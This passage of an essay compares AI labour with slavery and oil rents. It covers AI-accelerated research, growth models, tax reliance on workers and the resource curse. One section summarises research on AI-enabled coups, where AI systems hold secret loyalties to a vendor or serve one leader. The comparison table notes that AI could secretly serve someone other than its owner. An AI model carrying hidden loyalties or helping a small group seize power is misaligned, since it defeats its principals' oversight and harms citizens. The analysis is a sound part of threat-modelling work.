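Unlike enslaved workers, AI systems can help design better workers, and they already do part of that research. The most detailed outside study of the effect on AI progress is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and examined internal data.

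METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

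METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that guess.

Karthik Tadepalli disputes it. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for training, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

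progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental computing power^0.45

If AI tripled the effective labour and nothing else changed, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast (3^0.55). If the company also tripled its computing power for experiments, progress would be three times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's speed-up. That share depends partly on how credit is assigned, since AI deserves some credit for computing power that the company would not otherwise have bought.

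The need for experiments also means AI must speed up researchers far more than it speeds up progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that algorithms must improve two to three times faster to double overall progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must then become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI has made them about twelve times as productive.

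OpenAI's figures also show faster progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the company's models have improved at this task about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, as measured by their loss, or prediction error. But OpenAI tested the models on its own code, and larger training runs could have produced part of the gain.

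AI has also made discoveries in mathematics. An early example was FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs and another program scores the results. In 2023 it found an eight-dimensional cap set (a collection of grid points with no three in a line) larger than any previously known. This is invention in the strict sense, although a cap set is not a technique for producing goods.

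### Work that is hard to check

An AI system has no rest time to protect, so the ratchet effect has no obvious counterpart in AI labour. But an AI system's owner may still get less than its work appears to be worth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a 2026 paper, argues that the main limit on growth is the cost of having people check what AI produces, and that companies that skip this checking will accumulate "counterfeit utility", output that looks useful but is not.

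Slave owners had similar trouble checking some kinds of work. An overseer could weigh a day's cotton but could not easily tell whether someone had tended a delicate machine with care. METR's finding also concerns tasks with clear answers, and FunSearch could score its programs automatically. AI should therefore speed up invention most where results are easy to check. We are still largely guessing how much it speeds up work that takes years to judge, such as designing a school system.

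### Saving computing power

If AI labour replaced most human labour, computing power would be the scarce input for inventors to economise on. Researchers have long been reducing the amount they need. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that training a program to classify images as well as AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. Chips improving at their historical rate would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

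Later estimates vary widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into one scale and estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12 and better model designs by a factor of 3.7:

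12 × 3.7 ≈ 44 times in six years, or about 1.9 times a year

If the saving grew sixfold each year, it would reach about 47,000-fold over six years. Part of the gap is because Patel and Han studied only pretraining, and only on a small scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some techniques save little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones.

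Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since written in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains in the capability of the company's models. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, far less than outsiders had assumed, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

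Kaplan also compared three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, whose pretraining loss was almost identical. They scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gains came mainly from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and training rewards success. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of the three but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Developers had thus found a way to improve models without improving pretraining, although reinforcement learning also uses computing power.

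All this fits induced innovation but does not prove it. San's study of the Bracero programme compared crops that lost their foreign workers with crops that had hardly used any. A similar test here would need some AI developers to lose computing power suddenly while others kept theirs. Without such a test, we cannot rule out that the savings came from a large supply of good ideas instead.

The savings have not made computing power less valuable either. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Like the cotton gin, a more efficient algorithm can raise the value of the input that is still scarce, because each chip does more useful work.

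### Growth when AI does the research

Economists' models suggest that full automation would speed up innovation, but they differ on how much. In Restrepo's model, population growth limits technical progress until AI can do science. After that, progress depends on how fast computing power grows and can continue even if the population shrinks. Restrepo does not predict explosive growth.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, do find explosive growth under some conditions. In their model, advances in one field of research help others, and higher output funds more research. If these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, growth keeps accelerating. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, where output in the model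 becomes infinite, within six years. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so his model leaves out much of this feedback.

One limit on feedback is that some research steps must follow others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues that this could delay such an explosion. A thousand copies of an AI researcher can test a thousand ideas at once, but they must still wait for the result of one experiment before starting another that depends on it.

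Restrepo also assumes competitive markets, in which owners put computing power to its most productive use. The incentive claim is about owners who have reasons not to do that, so his model cannot show whether a few powerful owners would hold innovation back.

### Owners with something to protect

Owners of chips could be tempted to oppose new supply, just as some Mississippi slaveholders opposed new slave imports to protect the value of their own slaves. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) predicts that computing power may earn very high returns at first and ordinary returns once there is enough of it. Suppose a company rents out 1,000 chips at 10,000 a year each, and new factories would cut the rent to 6,000. The company would lose 4 million a year, so it would have reason to lobby against the factories.

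The same company would welcome an algorithm that doubled the work each chip could do, if it could find buyers for the extra work. Like the planters who neglected railways but bred better cotton, owners of AI labour may resist techniques that make their property easier to replace and adopt those that make it more productive. This prediction rests on the comparison with planters and on the arithmetic, because there is no good evidence yet that chip owners have blocked new supply.

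Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which is direct evidence that companies guard what they know. Secrecy protects a company's reward for inventing but slows adoption by others. Anthropic also gave safety reasons for wanting to slow AI development, so profit may not be its only motive.

### Customers and human skill

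AI systems buy nothing for themselves, so their effect on demand depends on what happens to the incomes of the people they replace. In Restrepo's model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker. Suppose AI produces 40 and people produce 60. If computing power grows tenfold, output becomes

400 + 60 = 460

Workers' share of income falls from 60 percent to 13 percent, but they still earn 60 and can buy as many stoves as before. A falling share therefore doesn't shrink the mass market unless wages themselves fall.

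Models disagree about how automation would affect wages. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that automation which lowers labour's share should raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. They also attribute 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to a falling labour share. Those estimates come from economies where people still did most of the work. In a review of models of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall. According to *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a shortage of something that computing power cannot replace, such as minerals, could stop growth and make wages collapse.

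Workers would do better if AI could not take over some essential physical jobs. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, a 2025 reply to Restrepo, shows that, under certain assumptions, workers would then keep a fixed share of output. If physical work accounted for 30 percent of the value of production, workers would keep 30 percent of output however much computing power grew.

Fewer people might still learn difficult skills. A course that costs 50,000 and raises pay by 10,000 a year pays for itself in five years, but if competition from AI cuts the gain to 2,500, that takes twenty. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* identifies checking the work of AI as the main constraint, and an AI economy could have too few people who can do it, just as the South had too few people with technical training. The comparison is loose, though, because slaveholders restricted schooling partly from fear of revolt,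 and AI can also teach.

### Who chooses the research

Jamaican planters and engineers improved mills and boiling houses, but owners had little reason to make cane-cutting less exhausting for slaves. Companies with AI labour would likewise aim their research at what pays. If wages held up, that would include goods for ordinary people. If most income went to a few owners, research into what they want would become more profitable and research on diseases of the poor less so. Governments and charities could pay for the neglected work, as they do now, if they had access to enough computing power.

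Outsiders know little about how AI companies divide their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making this information public and includes a snapshot of the company's own figures. But according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split computing power between safety and making models more capable during METR's assessment.

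Owners may also slow research deliberately. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up (Chan and Huamani 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Faisal writes that in late November the company delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. The closest parallel in the history of unfree labour is Vespasian, who supposedly refused a cheaper way to move columns for reasons unrelated to cost.

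## Would rulers who rely on AI labour still need their citizens' consent?

In most of the historical cases, rulers shared power with people who could withhold something the rulers needed, such as taxes, military service or knowledge of the harvest. AI systems might one day supply all of these. Two works from 2025 argue that governments would then lose their main reason to serve their citizens, and both cite oil states as a precedent.

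### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in The Intelligence Curse (2025), a series of online essays, that states and large companies look after ordinary people because those people earn them money as workers, customers and taxpayers, and can threaten their hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that lives off taxes gains when its citizens earn more, so it pays for schools, roads and reliable courts.

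A rentier state gets most of its money from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Drago and Laine argue that such a state gains little by educating people it does not need, and that people without money struggle to make demands. They think AI that could replace most workers would be more like oil than like the steam engine, because it takes enormous capital to develop, a few companies and governments would control it, and their income from it would not depend on human workers. They call the resulting loss of interest in people the intelligence curse.

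In reply to the common objection that parents will always want human teachers, Drago and Laine argue that a government with no use for educated workers would have no reason to pay for the schools.

They expect AI to do more damage than oil. Oil states have a reason to build other industries because their oil will run out, but AI will not run out. AI could also replace soldiers and civil servants, whom oil states still need. A state that shared its AI income with everyone might also fall behind rivals that reinvested theirs. In a later essay, they use bronze and iron as an ancient example of technology shifting power. Bronze was so scarce that only a small, dominant elite in chariots could carry bronze weapons. Iron was common enough to arm large armies of foot soldiers, and power spread more widely.

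The argument is weakest where it infers that people will lose political power once they stop bringing in money for the state, because they can still vote. In most rich democracies, pensioners receive more from the government than they pay in tax, yet politicians take care not to upset them. Drago and Laine accept that institutions can resist economic incentives for a while, but they expect those institutions to give way in the long run.

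### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that citizens could lose control of the state without anyone seizing power. People influence governments by voting and protesting, but also because the state needs them to pay taxes, serve in its army and police, and write, interpret and enforce its laws. If AI systems took over these roles, governments would have less reason to respond to what people want.

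Governments would have good reasons to let this happen. A country that kept people in jobs that AI did better might fall behind its rivals, and AI officials would be cheaper and would not take bribes or defy orders. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to advise them and to draft laws that few people could understand. The consent claim assumes that rulers stay in control, but Kulveit and colleagues go further and suggest that politicians might lose control too.

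Kulveit and colleagues rely on the same bargaining theory as Levi and other political scientists, and history only partly supports it. The tsars needed millions of peasants as taxpayers and soldiers but gave them no say in national government until the twentieth century. Being necessary gave people a chance to bargain, but they also had to be able to act together. If democracy rests partly on organisation, habit and law, it might weaken less when citizens lose economic importance than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

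### How much governments depend on workers now

The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, publishes the best comparable figures on where governments get their taxes. Its *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025) has final figures for 2023, and its *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) breaks them down by country.

| Share of tax revenue, 2023 | OECD average | United States | Norway | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
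| Personal income tax | 23.7% | 40.0% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Social security contributions | 25.5% | 23.5% | 22.2% | 7.3% |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9% | 8.6% | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| Taxes on consumption | 31.3% | 16.6% | 23.0% | 39.5% |

Not all personal income tax falls on wages, because people also pay it on dividends, rents and pensions. The OECD (2025) has worked out the split for 29 countries. In 15 of them, between 60 and 80 percent of the tax came from employees' pay. Applying that range to the average country, and counting social security contributions as taxes on work, gives

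25.5 + 0.6 × 23.7 ≈ 40 percent, and 25.5 + 0.8 × 23.7 ≈ 44 percent

About two-fifths of tax revenue comes directly from work. The figure is rough, because some countries fall outside the range and some contributions come from the self-employed. It also understates how much governments depend on wages, since people pay much of the tax on consumption out of their wages.

Governments' dependence on taxing workers is not shrinking yet. Personal income tax and social security contributions rose from a combined average of 11.3 percent of GDP in 1965 to 17 percent in 2023, while corporate tax rose from 2.1 to 3.8 percent, though the later average includes more countries. The OECD's *Tax revenue context* (2026) reports that, among 43 countries with preliminary figures for 2024, personal income tax revenue rose as a share of GDP in 33, while corporate tax revenue fell in 22 and rose in 17. Taxes on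 an average single worker took 35.1 percent of what it cost to employ them in 2025, the highest share since 2016, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026).

Drago and Laine suggest watching for when rich countries' revenue starts to look like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Corporate tax alone would be a misleading sign, because Colombia already gets a larger share of its taxes from companies than Norway does, and it holds competitive elections.

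AI could at first leave governments poorer. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models public finances in the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. When a machine replaces a worker, the same output may therefore bring in less tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that payroll taxes usually pay for pensions and health care, so the money for supporting workers would fall just as more of them needed help.

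In the earlier example based on Restrepo's model, AI output grew from 40 to 400 while workers still earned 60. Suppose the government taxes wages at 40 percent and income from AI at 20 percent.

| | Tax from wages | Tax from AI | Total | Workers' share of tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 24 | 8 | 32 | 75% |
| AI output grows tenfold | 24 | 80 | 104 | 23% |
| The same growth, but AI owners move their profits abroad | 24 | 0 | 24 | 100% |

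Workers pay the same amount of tax in each case. In the second row, the government could lose all of that tax and still have more money than before. In the third, it is poorer and depends entirely on workers. That row is extreme, but *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites research showing that companies can avoid corporate tax by shifting profits and intellectual property between countries. Rulers can stop needing taxpayers only if they can get hold of the income from AI, and the history of oil suggests that whether they can matters a great deal.

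### Does oil keep rulers in power?

The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not. Ross found at least limited support for the explanations that oil governments could keep taxes low and hand out favours, that they could afford stronger security forces, and that growth based on oil did not bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy.

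*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, challenged the claim that resource wealth holds back democracy. A country with weak courts and little industry may stay authoritarian and also depend on oil because it has little else to sell. Comparing it with a country like Denmark would wrongly suggest that oil caused the authoritarianism. Haber and Menaldo collected data going back to 1800 to compare each country with its own past, and found no sign that resource wealth had this effect.

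Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the result depended on the period. No country produced oil worth $100 a person before 1918, and only four did as late as 1949, so most of the two centuries of data contained little evidence about oil. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also took most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry, mostly between 1973 and 1976, or forced better terms on the companies.

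From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it democratised more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries producing more than $500 of oil per person as oil producers, the difference was fivefold. In 2017 the political scientist Ranjit Lall used statistical estimates to fill in missing values in Haber and Menaldo's data and reached the same conclusion as Andersen and Ross.

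Together these studies are good evidence that oil has helped dictatorships last since about 1980, though regional differences could explain part of the gap between oil producers and other countries. Six of the eleven states that were already large producers in 1960 lie around the Persian Gulf, while many of the countries that became democratic after 1980 were in Latin America and Eastern Europe, where military rule and Soviet power were collapsing.

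According to this finding, oil began to protect rulers when they took the profits from foreign companies. Private companies own most of today's AI systems, so a government that wanted to fund itself from AI would first have to tax those companies effectively, take them over or start its own.

The oil studies are less informative about the countries where people worry most about AI, because they mainly examine whether dictatorships become democracies, not whether democracies collapse. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study in which Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies did not.

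### Generous rulers and Norway

Oil-rich rulers vary widely in how they treat their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both very poor around 1970 and later earned just over $8,000 a person each year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

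Eibl and Hertog trace the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. In the 1960s and 1970s Oman's sultans faced an organised rebellion and used schools and clinics to win people over. Eibl and Hertog then tested this worldwide. In oil-rich countries where a movement tried to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in oil-rich countries without such a threat. The results for primary enrolment were mixed. Separatist movements did not have this effect, nor did threats in countries without oil, where governments had less money to spend on both soldiers and schools.

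This supports half of Drago and Laine's account. Even rulers who did not need taxes looked after their people if they feared them. But the Omanis gained services without gaining power. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers prefer handing out welfare to sharing power because welfare leaves them in control, so a high rate of school enrolment is poor evidence that a ruler is accountable to his people.

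Drago and Laine doubt that concessions made under threat would last. A ruler could later return to repression, and AI surveillance and armed drones might make rebellion hopeless. Eibl and Hertog think welfare is harder to withdraw than this suggests, because cuts give opponents something to unite against. Which view is right depends on whether opponents could still organise under AI surveillance.

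Norway is the usual counterexample. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 a person, yet the country remains one of the world's most democratic. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable and honest civil service, before it found oil in 1969. Voters therefore already controlled the government that received the money.

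Norway also still needs its people's work. Personal income tax and social security contributions came to almost 19 percent of its GDP in 2023, slightly more than the OECD average of 17 percent. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well, but its democracy has never had to survive under a government that didn't need taxpayers.

### Is AI labour more like oil or like slaves?

| | Oil | Slaves | AI labour |
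|---|---|---|---|
| What it gives the owner | Money | Money, many kinds of work, sometimes soldiers | Money, many kinds of work, possibly soldiers |
| People the owner still needs | Engineers, officials and an army | Overseers, patrols and an army | Engineers and people to check the work |
| Can it resist the owner? | No | Yes, by fleeing, rebelling or working slowly | It may fail to do what the owner wants, or secretly serve someone else |
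| Will it run out? | Yes | Only if owners cannot replace those who die or escape | No, as long as there are chips and electricity |

AI labour is closer to slave labour than to oil in the work it can do. Oil brings in money, but an oil state still has to find people to teach, build and keep accounts.

Oil is a better guide than slavery to how AI labour would affect the balance of power between rulers and citizens. Slaveholders lived among people who had good reason to revolt, so they needed free men for patrols and, as the Confederacy found, for armies. Owners of AI labour would not need patrols to stop it running away. Citizens' work could therefore lose its value, as free labourers' work did where slaves replaced them, without citizens becoming valuable as guards, as free men did in slave societies.

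The rulers of Gulf states such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates already need little tax or labour from their own citizens. Nearly nine in ten residents of these two countries are foreigners, who do most of the work in private companies and have no vote. Citizens live comfortably, with public jobs and generous benefits, but have very little say in government. Kulveit and colleagues call a similar outcome "relative disempowerment", in which people may be well off but no longer influence the decisions that affect them.

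If Morgan was right that Virginia's planters shared power with white farmers because slaves did the work, owners of AI might similarly accept broad voting rights once voters' demands no longer raised their wage bill. But voters who had lost their jobs would want a share of the income from AI, and the owners would want to protect that income most.

### AI in armies and police forces

Governments can use force only if enough people carry out their orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners took power in Moscow, but their special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such refusals protect citizens, as does the risk that soldiers will turn on a government that mistreats the people they come from. AI systems that ran surveillance, policing and weapons could remove both protections. Medieval sultans bought mamluks,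 or enslaved soldiers, partly to escape the same limits, but the mamluks had ambitions of their own and overthrew Egypt's ruling dynasty in 1250.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Forethought, the research group that published their report, considers the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials the people most likely to try. The report identifies three dangers, each with a rough counterpart in the history of slave soldiers:

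- An AI workforce could be loyal to one leader alone. This is what the sultans wanted from their mamluks, but a sultan could not pass that loyalty on to his son. Whoever inherited control of an AI army might inherit its obedience too.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A president who bought a police system from a company might find that it served the company, much as a sultan might buy soldiers who still answered to their old commander.
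- A few people could have sole access to AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning strategy or hacking. Nobody else could then match them, just as Egypt's farmers could not match trained cavalry.

Ross's review *Politics of the resource curse* concludes that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Blaydes and Chaney found that Muslim rulers, many of whom relied on slave soldiers (mamluks), had shorter reigns than European kings. The difference may be that soldiers, unlike oil revenue, can mutiny. An AI army that reliably obeyed its controller would make him safer, as oil does, while one that did not could overthrow him, as the mamluks did. Neither outcome would make him more accountable to citizens.

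Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so the report is a forecast. Davidson and colleagues propose that developers write and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and give several parties access to the most advanced models. They also want governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a state doesn't depend on one company as al-Salih's family depended on a single regiment. But a leader who already controlled the government could ignore this purchasing rule unless courts or legislators could enforce it.

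### Elections, early laws and shared ownership

One reply to both works is that democracies already have elections and courts, which do not disappear when workers stop being useful. Norway's experience and the research on oil discoveries support this. In Athens, too, silver from the mines strengthened poor citizens because their assembly already decided how to spend it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that leaders would lose less by taking rights away from people they no longer needed. That can happen, but the American South suggests that people can also lose their rights while their labour is still needed. Planters continued to need Black workers, yet most Black men lost the vote after the federal troops who had protected it left.

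Another reply is to act while governments still depend on their citizens. *Position* (2026) argues that governments must introduce a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, before they lose the incentive to do so. The paper overstates the evidence from oil when it says that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. A government living off a token tax would also need its citizens less, so the tax would help them only if they controlled how the government spent the revenue.

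Alaska has tried to commit in advance to sharing oil money with its residents. Since 1982 it has paid almost all of them a yearly dividend from an oil fund. In 2016 the governor, facing a large deficit, vetoed about half of the money, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that he had the power to do so. A candidate who promised full payments won the next election, but the legislature did not restore them. The dividend survived, but politicians set its size each year.

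Kulveit and colleagues object more broadly to relying on the state to share out the income from AI. In their view, redistribution would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse. A government that taxes its citizens depends on them, but one that pays them an income has power over them because it can threaten to stop the payments.

Wide ownership of AI is meant to avoid this. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* describes proposals to give every citizen a stake in companies, which the economist Julian Le Grand calls universal basic capital, or to create a public fund that invests in companies and shares the returns. Drago and Laine also want to prevent any single company or government from monopolising AI, and to develop technology that helps people keep earning their own money.

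A public fund leaves the money in the government's hands, but shares that people hold in their own names would put them closer to the position of Polish nobles, whose grain income the king did not control. People can still lose their shares. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply, while a few businessmen gained control of the most valuable firms. Shares also protect people only if courts can stop the government from confiscating them, so ownership would strengthen democratic institutions but could not replace those institutions.

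### What would have to change

The consent claim would apply in full only if rulers could do without everything that citizens now supply.

| What governments need from citizens | Today | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About two-fifths of tax revenue in OECD countries comes directly from work | AI pays for most of government, and the government can tax or own it |
| Force | People staff armies and police forces and can refuse orders | A few people can control the population with machines that obey them |
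| Cooperation | Officials carry out policy, and most people pay taxes and obey laws willingly | AI systems can run the state and enforce its rules without much help |
| Votes | Governments in democracies lose office if they lose elections | Leaders can ignore elections and courts without serious risk |

Meeting only one of these conditions would not let a government do without its citizens' consent. A government funded by AI but reliant on human soldiers would resemble an oil state, and might still be generous if it feared a revolt. A government with an AI army but no way to tax AI companies would still need workers, who could slow down, hide income or leave. In the earlier bargaining example, the ruler gave up on agreement only when slaves replaced what his subjects supplied or greatly increased what he could take by force. AI could do both at once, but the tax figures show that replacement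 has barely begun.

Even a ruler who met all four conditions might still depend on others. If he rented his army and civil service from one AI company, he would need that company's consent instead of his citizens'. Like the Polish nobles, the company could bargain with the ruler for itself and would have no reason to ask for anything for the public.
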